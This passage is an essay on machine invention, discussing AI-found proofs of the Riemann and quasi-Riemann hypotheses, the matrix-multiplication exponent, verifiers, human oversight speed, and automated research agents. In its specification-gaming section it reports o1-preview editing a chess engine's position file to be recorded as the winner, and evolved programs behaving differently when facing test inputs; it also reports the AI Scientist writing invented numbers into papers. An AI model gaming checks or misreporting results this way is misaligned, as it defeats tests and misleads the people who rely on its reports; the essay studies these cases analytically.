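The proof's ingredients were less surprising than its conclusion. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in a Hindustan Times article that it uses many things people had toyed with, perhaps without "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity" to put them together. One ingredient is a family of quantities called cubic Gauss sums. *A Numerical Mystery From the 19th Century Finally Gets Solved*, in Nautilus, describes how Ernst Kummer calculated 45 of them by hand, noticed a pattern and gave up. In 1978 Samuel Patterson proposed an explanation for the sums' behaviour, which Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł, mathematicians at the California Institute of Technology,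 eventually proved. According to kwnorton in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, their techniques contributed to the AI's work on the zeta function.

In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) describes how the argument turns a difficult sum into cubic Gauss sums. It then uses a symmetry of those sums, known since 1977, to exchange one family of cases for another that mathematicians could already control well on average. Xie grades the overall design as a combination that leans towards new.

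So this was mainly combinational creativity, yet it produced something that leading mathematicians had not expected to see in their lifetimes, which shows that Boden's kinds do not rank ideas by importance. Others have already built on the proof. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps its exact formulas and lowers the limit below 7/8. A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis followed in November, and its ingredients looked completely different to Keating.

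### The exponent 9/4

The same release contained a harder case for Franceschelli and Musolesi. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, describes how the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows as n gets very large. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and no method can take fewer than n², because the answer contains n² numbers. By 2026 decades of effort had brought the exponent down to about 2.371, and many researchers hoped to reach 2. Quanta Magazine, in *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021), reported that researchers' opinions on whether 2 was reachable depended on their sense of how the world should be.

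OpenAI's October proof lowered the exponent for matrix multiplication to 9/4, or 2.25. In November the company released a second proof, showing that the exponent can go no lower. The written proof covers methods that add, subtract, multiply and divide. The computer-checked version covers only methods that don't divide, according to a Russian news report, *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). For n = 10,000, n³ is a trillion, n^2.371 is about 3 billion, n^2.25 is one billion and n² is 100 million. These figures leave out constant factors, which can be enormous.

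The October proof starts from polynomials. Multiplying 2 + 3t by 4 + 5t in the ordinary way takes four multiplications of coefficients. But the product has the form a + bt + ct², and its values at three points determine it:

- At t = 0, the values are 2 and 4, and their product is 8.
- At t = 1, the values are 5 and 9, and their product is 45.
- At t = −1, the values are −1 and −1, and their product is 1.

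The only polynomial of this form that fits all three is 8 + 22t + 15t². Finding it takes only additions and divisions by fixed numbers, which don't count here, so the method uses three multiplications instead of four. In general, multiplying two polynomials with a and b coefficients takes only a + b − 1 multiplications instead of ab.

*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains how this helps with matrices. The simplest polynomial product, a constant times a polynomial, is also the simplest matrix product, a number times a row of numbers. Matrix products of any size can be built from that. The proof then combines several multiplications into one. To multiply f by two short polynomials, one can put them at opposite ends of a long polynomial, multiply once, and read off both answers. The proof fits a third, slightly different multiplication into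 the gap between them. Repeating such steps in the right proportions gives 9/4.

Amanov and colleagues say that the proof uses new ideas, and they prove that its ingredients can't bring the exponent any lower. Xie considers it new for a proof of this kind of bound, but notes that part of it follows a template in a 2026 paper that the manuscript does not cite. The original proof showed that fast methods exist without giving one. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, Pass (2026) generalized one of the proof's constructions and used the resulting technique to write down an explicit method.

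The November proof may be even more surprising. It concerns networks that check lists for repeated entries, and shows that faster matrix multiplication would allow many such networks to be compressed into an impossibly small one. Kasanmascheff reports that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the figure of 2.25 than by the prospect of proving any exponent above 2. Two other researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, then noticed a result in the manuscript that OpenAI had not announced. According to their analysis, recounted in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, one intermediate step shows that the number of logic gates needed to check a list for repeats grows faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove such bounds for general circuits since the early 1970s.

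I would put this work close to Boden's blurred border between exploration and transformation, on the side of exploration. The October proof brought a different object, the polynomial, to the centre of an old problem, and the November proof goes against many researchers' hope of reaching 2. But polynomials, the general framework and the definition of ω were all decades old, and neither proof changes what anyone means by a matrix in the way that Kekulé changed what chemists meant by a molecule.

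Xie's wider survey suggests the same. He looked at 38 of the 372 groups, chosen because their problems are famous, and graded many of the devices in them as new. A recurring pattern was the use of an established method in a new setting, such as a 2009 theorem about simple circuits used in a proof about whole numbers. He found no new foundational theory on the scale of the few that have reorganised large parts of modern mathematics. His grades are provisional because they come from AI readings of the manuscripts and from literature searches that varied in depth.

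### How a model gets away from its examples

Most of these systems depend on the same procedure. The machine generates many candidates, a verifier (a test that separates good candidates from bad ones) checks them, and the machine keeps the best and starts its next search from those. The best candidates can also serve as training data, which makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.

A little arithmetic shows why this works. Suppose a model has a chance of one in 10,000 of hitting on a particular idea in one attempt. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts contains it is

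1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N

which is about 63% for 10,000 attempts and over 99% for 50,000. Now suppose that a discovery takes five such ideas in a row. A single attempt contains all five with a probability of 1 in 10²⁰, and no computer could make enough attempts. But if a verifier can confirm each idea before the search for the next begins, each takes 10,000 attempts on average, and all five take 50,000. Real discoveries seldom divide so neatly, but this is the advantage of checking along the way.

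Evolution works like this too. Ord explains that random changes to DNA can specify a body unlike any that has existed, and the environment tests whether it is any good. Through many small steps, evolution got from single cells to eyes and brains, which he considers well outside the range of what was alive three billion years ago.

Reinforcement learning puts the procedure into the model. After enough training on checked answers, the model's probabilities reflect what passes the check as well as what people write. That may be why OpenAI's model could do so much in a single run. According to thezvi, the company gave it about 4,000 problems, mostly with one standard prompt, and it used an average of three hours of computing for each solution found. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a model that worked out its arguments first and then rewrote each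 one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

This largely answers the first step of Franceschelli and Musolesi's argument. That step holds for a model that has only learned to predict human text and gets one try. They make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern, and the systems behind the recent results have had a great deal of further training. Each small proposal may still resemble something a person might write, but the proposals add up, just as mutations do, though each is only a small change to an existing animal.

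Such systems don't necessarily transform anything. A verifier rewards whatever passes, and in mathematics a clever combination of old tools usually passes more easily than a new theory. But a fixed verifier doesn't rule transformation out either. The Sussex team scored their circuits on oscillation throughout, and the circuits still acquired a new sense on the way to a better score. The third step therefore no longer follows from how language models work. It is a claim about what they have done so far, and the 9/4 proof is the best evidence against it.

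Further evidence may be hard to get. Franceschelli and Musolesi think it may be impossible to test for transformation, because whoever designs the test has to think of the missing dimension first. They expect to recognise a transformation only when it happens, for instance if an agent invents a new kind of geometry or artistic style.

### Where there is no reliable test

Mathematics has about the best verifier there is, but even that has gaps. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026) notes that OpenAI said it had formalised about 42% of the 722 manuscripts in Lean. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn at least three of the manuscripts and corrected twelve. According to thezvi, the three came from a group without Lean proofs. Lean also checks only the statement it is given, so if that statement was mistranslated from English, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

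Lean can't test whether a theorem is worth proving or a definition is good, either. The *Hindustan Times* article gives the example of negative numbers. Nobody could subtract three from two until someone had the concept, which no calculation would have supplied. Mathematicians call this side of their work theory building, and it is still unclear whether AI can do it.

In the natural sciences, experiments are reliable tests, but slow. The Berkeley battery laboratory made about seven samples a day, whereas a computer can score thousands of programs in that time. Simulations are faster than experiments, but their results are only as reliable as the physics built into them.

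In the arts, there may be no test to run. Boden says it is relatively easy to make a program transform its own images, and much harder to state our aesthetic values clearly enough for the program to judge the results. In 1991, Karl Sims built a program that bred pictures by random changes. He had people choose which pictures should have offspring because he didn't know what to tell the computer to prefer. Franceschelli and Musolesi similarly say that self-improving agents can work only on tasks where they can measure the outcome, which is hard in creative fields.

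Machine invention is therefore likely to be uneven. According to thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on the dangers of AI, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* instead raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

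When no other verifier is available, developers can use human opinion, either by asking people directly or by training a second model to predict their ratings. This works for polishing a letter but is a poor way to find transformational ideas, because those break rules that the raters still accept. Doctors reviled Ignaz Semmelweis for saying that they could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands. A model trained on their opinions would have rated his idea poorly, though a count of deaths on the wards would have supported it. Vincent van Gogh sold one painting in his lifetime, and no similar count could have shown the value of his work.

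## What it means for machines to outpace human imagination

A machine's invention might be harder to deal with, in three ways, than Semmelweis's instructions, which the doctors who reviled him at least understood. If a machine designs a drug, chemists may have been unable to foresee it because none of them would have thought of that molecule. They may study the molecule and still not understand why it works. Or they may work this out only after a million patients have taken the drug.

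These failures of foresight, understanding and speed can occur separately and without machines. People took aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it acts on the body.

### Foresight

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about a greatly amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell turned it down and told him nobody could write it. Vinge later argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that the real future posed a similar problem, because the old ways of forecasting would stop working once machines became more intelligent than people.

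Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in articles for the website Arbital in the mid-2010s, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves. But they knew it would choose moves that led towards winning, and they could predict the result of a game better than they could predict the moves.

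Chess ratings make this kind of prediction exact. If R is a rating worked out from past results, a player's expected score in one game, counting a draw as half a point, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R_player)/400))

The Elo formula uses the difference between two players' ratings, not their moves, to calculate expected scores. A player rated 400 points above the opponent should score about 0.91 per game, and one rated 800 points above about 0.99.

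Uncertainty about a stronger player's moves is different from uncertainty about a random process, as Yudkowsky explains in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). Suppose a club player assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to a chess champion's three most likely moves, and these prove accurate over many games. If a spinner that picked moves with those probabilities replaced the champion, the club player could predict the next move just as well, but should no longer expect the champion's side to win. The champion picks the second move when it suits the position, whereas the spinner picks it 30% of the time regardless of the position.

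Predicting that the champion will win requires knowing the champion's goal, strength and permitted moves. Yudkowsky's term "cognitive uncontainability" describes cases where the permitted moves are unknown. An agent is cognitively uncontainable for a person in a given domain if that person can't hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner, although the beginner knows that every strategy consists of legal moves.

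Yudkowsky illustrates a stronger form by asking how someone in the tenth century would expect people in the twentieth to cool a house. They might suggest moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. They would not suggest air conditioning, and even with a blueprint they would have no reason to expect the machine to work, because it relies on facts about pressure and electricity that nobody had discovered.

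If people can't see how a machine could get around a barrier, that is weak evidence that it can't. But this doesn't justify crediting a machine with the power to do anything, since no intelligence can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Yudkowsky's case for uncontainability is strongest in domains that are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology.

### When the machine takes the instructions literally

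Specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a specification in an unintended way, has been surprising researchers for decades. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues collected first-hand stories from people who evolved designs much as the Sussex team evolved its circuits. In one, students' programs competed at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One evolved program won many games by placing a piece very far away, because opposing programs ran out of memory and crashed when they expanded their stored board to include that square.

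Another group wanted a six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and assumed that some contact was necessary. The search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows.

Charles Ofria, who studied small self-copying programs, wanted to remove any mutation that made a program copy itself faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs, while still copying quickly everywhere else. When he changed the test inputs to match the normal ones, the programs evolved to behave partly at random, so some fast copiers passed the test by chance.

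Language models do this too. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told several models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than they were. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes found the file that recorded the position, edited it so that Stockfish was losing, and won when Stockfish resigned.

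A spectator who thought o1-preview could only make legal chess moves would have expected it to lose. Someone who knew it would find some way to be recorded as the winner would have predicted the result correctly, but might still have expected it to win by playing chess. Knowing a machine's goal therefore lets people predict only that the outcome will meet the specification, which may leave out most of what they care about.

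All of these tricks, including the robot on its back, were easy to understand afterwards. The researchers had failed to foresee them, and usually corrected the specification once they saw what was wrong.

### A result that forecasters did not expect

With the Riemann hypothesis, people failed to foresee even the outcome. In August 2026 Scientific American wrote that neither humans nor AI had brought a proof any closer. Claude had just made progress on a related question about prime numbers, and Anthropic described that result as an unintended by-product of a request to tackle the hypothesis itself. In October the mathematician Terence Tao said that the problem needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050". The forecasting site Metaculus was pointing to 2035 just before the announcement, according to thezvi, and Claude itself gave a proof within 40 days a chance of 0.05%. Professional-level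 forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would fall by the end of the year, as Understanding AI reports. (The hypothesis was one of seven such problems, each with a prize of $1 million.)

A few people did better, including one man who won $200 by betting in December 2024 that a proof would come by the end of 2026.

The chess argument helps explain why so many were wrong. People can predict that a stronger player will win only if they already know which player is stronger. In chess they can learn this from ratings, which summarise many games against opponents of known strength. An unsolved problem has no rating, so nobody could say how much stronger than the existing systems a machine would have to be to solve it.

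### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on November 20 in a four-page note on his website. The proof was a separate download of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). He had started serious work on October 6. The decisive step came on November 15, and by the next day he and Claude had also proved a generalised version that covers a wider family of functions.

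Alpöge chose the direction. He started from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov wanted to show that certain points were few in number. He built a function that was zero at every one of them, and zero several times over, as (t − 5)³ is zero three times over at t = 5. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so if a polynomial of degree D has a zero of multiplicity m at each of N points, then

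N × m ≤ D

If the degree is 30 and every zero counts three times, there can be at most 10 points. Higher multiplicity gives a tighter limit.

Mathematicians test for multiplicity by differentiating, but whole numbers have no derivatives. In a toy version of the problem, Alpöge had noticed two ideas that together might get around this, and he led Claude to a setting where they could apply. The substitute for multiplicity was a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. In the note, which thezvi quotes, Alpöge says that Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, so a sum up to one million would need a chain of a thousand. He expected this one line to make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and said there were tens of similar moments.

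Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a central idea of the finished argument, which resembles Stepanov's limit. The proof constructs objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large. These requirements conflict because a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024 in size.

Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since he was a student, and his preparation let him steer the model, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* explains. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared Alpöge and the model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

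By the end, though, Alpöge could not fully follow Claude. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", in words quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). His weak spot was the theory of higher-rank automorphic forms, a broad class of highly symmetrical functions, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). In a footnote he warned that his account of Claude's parts, which he had taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that one did not fully understand, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

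According to the note, a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. Newspapers around the world repeated the figure, but Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge said on November 23 that it had been a joke and apologised. He had not wanted to attach a poor machine-written account to such a famous problem. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage", though it compiled.

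### Checking a proof and understanding it

At 50 lines to a page and 20 pages a day, a person would take about 48 years to read the code of the original proof. Con-leche, one of the programs that checked it, took three minutes and 15 seconds.

Such a program can work quickly because it doesn't need to understand the argument. Lean relies on a small piece of code called a kernel, which applies basic rules of logic to each step and rejects any that doesn't follow. Programmers have written several kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. According to Mint, con-leche and another checker come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

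People still had to check that the file stated the right theorem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, confirmed that the code proved the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, defines it. He found that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms, and he ran several checkers, which all accepted it. On November 21, one day after the announcement, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified that the proof was correct.

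The proof settled whether the hypothesis is true but didn't explain why. Mathematicians mostly want an explanation from a proof because they can use the idea again. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, told the Hindustan Times that people knew the proof was correct but didn't know what it was.

Keating noticed at first glance that the Riemann proof's ingredients differed from those of the quasi-Riemann proof. His Oxford colleague James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a deep new concept and how much was existing technique. In March, Tao had said that the problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. He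 compares its approach to that of Deep Blue, which searched further ahead than any human could. But Root.cz describes a surprising link between prime numbers, elliptic curves and theta functions, which would fit Tao's idea of a new connection.

If that is right, the proof is hard for people mainly because it is long and draws on many fields at once. That is a smaller obstacle than a concept the human mind can't grasp, because people can divide the work among specialists or look for a shorter argument.

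### How far people can catch up

Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the proof almost immediately. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two new versions, made with Claude's help, that prove the same results as the original. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the version designed to be readable has about 300,000 lines and the compact one has 76,000. The compact version is 99.6% shorter than the original and would take 76 days to read at 1,000 lines a day. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking it on November 26 and found no errors.

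Lean code is still a poor way to learn mathematics, so others have been writing the argument out in ordinary language. Rubinstein set out the main argument in 15 steps. His account, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages but still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. Two longer expositions, mentioned on Root.cz, run to 1,155 and 1,687 pages. At 20 pages a day, they would take about two and three months to read. AI did much of the work on both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

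On December 2 the Berkeley mathematician Olga Holtz posted a much shorter derivation, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026). MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) welcomed it as a six-page account of the discovery's logical core. But Holtz says in the paper that it does not derive one of the estimates the proof needs. Maynard said in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understood the proof.

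This is fast progress for two weeks, though machines did a large share of it. It doesn't guarantee that the remaining gap will close. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. Two decades later another team cut the number to 633, still too many to check by hand. Alpöge is more hopeful about his own theorem. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议*, he has always thought that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be simple, and he takes the many hard steps as a sign that mathematicians still lack the right framework.

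Board games offer older evidence, and the machines' ideas have had time to spread among players. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' equivalent of AlphaGo's move 37. If so, that is encouraging, because Go players learned from AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a modern Go program to judge the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. After AlphaGo appeared, the professionals chose better moves and more often played ones that nobody had tried before.

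Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people could learn a machine's ideas directly. They used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Inside the program, each position becomes a long list of numbers, z. The team compared the positions along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with those along a line it rejected, and looked for a direction v that separated them:

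v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Such a direction is a candidate concept, meaning something AlphaZero takes into account when it chooses a plan. It has no name or explanation, so the team needed other ways to tell whether it was worth teaching. They trained a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero on example positions and kept a concept only if the training helped that version find good moves in other positions of the same kind. They also dropped concepts that human games expressed about as well as AlphaZero's games did.

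Four leading grandmasters then each tried to find the best moves in a set of positions. Next they studied AlphaZero's choices and calculations for those positions, and then tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The team had also discarded anything another machine couldn't learn, which made success more likely. So the study shows that some of AlphaZero's chess knowledge is both new to experts and teachable, but not how much. The grandmasters chose better moves in these positions but remained far below AlphaZero's overall strength.

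### Speed

Wiener feared that a machine could finish its task before people understood what it was doing, so that their criticism might be "ineffective until long after it is relevant". This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than people, just as a driver who understands cars well can still hit a wall if he reacts too slowly.

His argument comes down to a comparison of times. People can prevent a harm only if

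time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Wiener's bottle factory fails on the first term, because its owner learns six months too late that he should have stopped it. If the factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and customers buy 6,000 (both numbers are invented), the surplus after 180 days is 720,000 bottles. The owner was able to understand the problem and could have switched the factory off on any of those days, but he didn't know about the surplus.

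Wiener compared this to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles work but the brain no longer receives signals about their position, so the patient can't stand up. An off switch is similarly useless to people who don't know when to press it. He concluded that people's understanding of a machine has to develop at the same pace as its performance.

Something much like the bottle factory happened on the New York stock market in August 2012. The trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on most of its servers but missed one. The program on that server invented nothing, but it began to send orders that nobody wanted. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, Knight made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. Its staff knew that something was wrong but not what. In one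 attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new software from the servers where it was working properly, which made things worse.

People's slowness to understand did no such damage in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof took about six weeks to find, and people will probably need much longer to absorb it, but the theorem causes no harm in the meantime. The delay could be harmful if someone used a result before anyone understood it, for example in a trading system or a weapon.

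Volume is another problem. Wiener gave science as an example of a process much slower than a human life, in which fifty years are like a day. OpenAI's October release alone contained 372 groups of manuscripts. The paper on the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was 199 pages long, and if every group were that long, one person reading 20 pages a day would need about ten years to read them all. A hundred specialists sharing the work could finish in just over five weeks. If releases of that size came every month, though, they would fall behind, and unread proofs would pile up even if each one was perfectly understandable.

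### Where machines have outpaced people

The evidence is strongest for foresight. Machines regularly find things people didn't expect in games, programming, engineering design and mathematics, where a machine can try many options and test them. The elbow-walking robot shows that this can happen even with simple methods and a problem that experts think they understand. It is much harder to say whether machines have outpaced human foresight in politics or the arts, where there is often no agreed test of a good result.

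Machines have outpaced human understanding in parts of mathematics, at least for now, and in chess and Go, where experts have learned some of the knowledge encoded in the programs. Nobody has shown that any of these cases involves an idea people can't understand. That would be hard to show, since a failure to understand something after two weeks, or even fifty years, doesn't prove that nobody ever will.

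Speed matters most where machines act directly on the world, as they do in financial markets and computer networks. People can be too late to intervene there even when the machine's behaviour is simple. In mathematics, people can usually take their time, unless they start to depend on results faster than anyone can study them.

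## How much of an invention a machine can supply without people

An invention takes five kinds of work: choosing the problem, having an idea for solving it, carrying the idea out, judging the result and deciding whether to use it. One person can do all five, but people usually share them. For the Riemann proof, Alpöge chose the problem and decided to publish, and Claude did much of the work in between.

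A machine may do nearly all the hours of work on an invention and still have no part in choosing the problem. The most detailed figures on how people and machines divide the work come from AI companies, which now use their own models for much of their research. These companies also sell the models, so it matters how they arrived at the figures.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition leaves the choice of problem to people. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its next goal is to build an automated AI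 researcher by March 2028. That system would also work under human supervision.

The figure that drew the most attention was 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, as of mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so a researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each reaches 3.1 in a day. Before June, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked.

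The number measures time, not results. An agent that spends all night on a bug and never fixes it adds as much to it as one that spends the same time finding an important improvement. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who maintain the computers, and its data cover most but not all use of agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day. Calendar days include weekends, so the two figures can't be compared to get a growth rate.

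OpenAI used a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to sort the agents' text into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

This fits OpenAI's statement that people choose the problems, but it is weak evidence on its own, because even if agents made the big decisions, those decisions would be a small part of what they wrote. The instruction "Drop the spinels and study the impurity" would have redirected the Berkeley battery laboratory in seven words, while the code for one experiment can take thousands.

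### Success rates and what they leave out

OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. In the six months to July, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A task counts towards that share whether it needed a single hint or an afternoon of corrections.

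A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed in November with estimates of how often agents succeeded on their own:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also cites the report's figures of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

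Because of these differences, the overall rate can change even if the agents don't. Suppose agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 20% of coding tasks. If researchers give them 10 monitoring tasks and 90 coding tasks, the overall rate is 26%. If researchers learn what agents are good at and give them 50 of each, it rises to 50%. OpenAI warned that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. But the September report found that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks, which could hide some of the agents' progress.

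A success rate of 46% also means that somebody has to find out which results to trust. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates how long a task can be if agents are to succeed 80% of the time. From OpenAI's data he gets about 16 minutes, even after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Similar data from Google give about nine minutes. Estimates based on the standard tests of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam attributes this to such tests using tasks a computer can mark as passed or failed, while real work is messier. Part of the gap also arises because METR measures a task's length by the time a generally skilled programmer would need, and a specialist in the field may be much faster.

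### Who had the ideas

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. According to Infobae, one researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

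These are recollections, and people may overrate their own part in a long conversation. Still, they suggest that agents had begun to contribute ideas in at least one area within a few months. Researchers complained that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

Anthropic measures its own research on a six-step scale, also from Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that a model "leads" work at the fifth step, meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At the sixth step, full autonomy, a system would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use with no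 human involvement. That covers all five parts of an invention, and Anthropic found no work at that level in any area it measured.

### The AI Scientist

Some developers have tried to automate the whole research cycle. In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI introduced the AI Scientist, a program that uses a language model to propose ideas, write and run computer experiments, and turn the results into a paper. Sakana wrote that the program needed no human intervention "except for initial preparation".

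Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the program independently and found that it needed considerable preparation. They had expected to type in a request, but they had to supply a research goal, a working experiment in a special format and some starting ideas. Their goal was to reduce the energy used by recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and they gave the AI Scientist two ideas of their own.

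Starting from two supplied ideas, the AI Scientist generated ten more and labelled all twelve as new. Several were well known, and one of the supplied ideas had already appeared in papers under the same name. The program judged novelty by searching a database for keywords. Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. Another was supposed to compare four values of a setting but left it at 2 throughout. Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers.

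The AI Scientist also reviews papers, and it recommended rejecting all seven of its own. The rejections were justified, but the reviews missed the most serious errors. It also rejected nine of ten human papers, including four of the five that human reviewers had accepted. Each AI paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work. Beel and colleagues compared the results to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline.

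They used a language model from May 2024. A later version of the AI Scientist did better, writing a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The Decoder reports that people provided only the topic and selected the three most promising papers to submit. Human reviewers accepted one, which Sakana withdrew as agreed beforehand. Workshops accept 60 to 70% of papers, compared with 20 to 30% for main conferences, and Sakana acknowledged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada et al., 2026), published in *Nature*, describes the system and warns that such programs could overwhelm peer review.

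A person who only chooses which of a program's papers to submit can still contribute much of their apparent quality. Suppose one paper in ten is good enough and the program writes thirty. An expert who picks the best three will probably submit three good papers, but three picked at random will usually include none.

### When the judges already know the problem well

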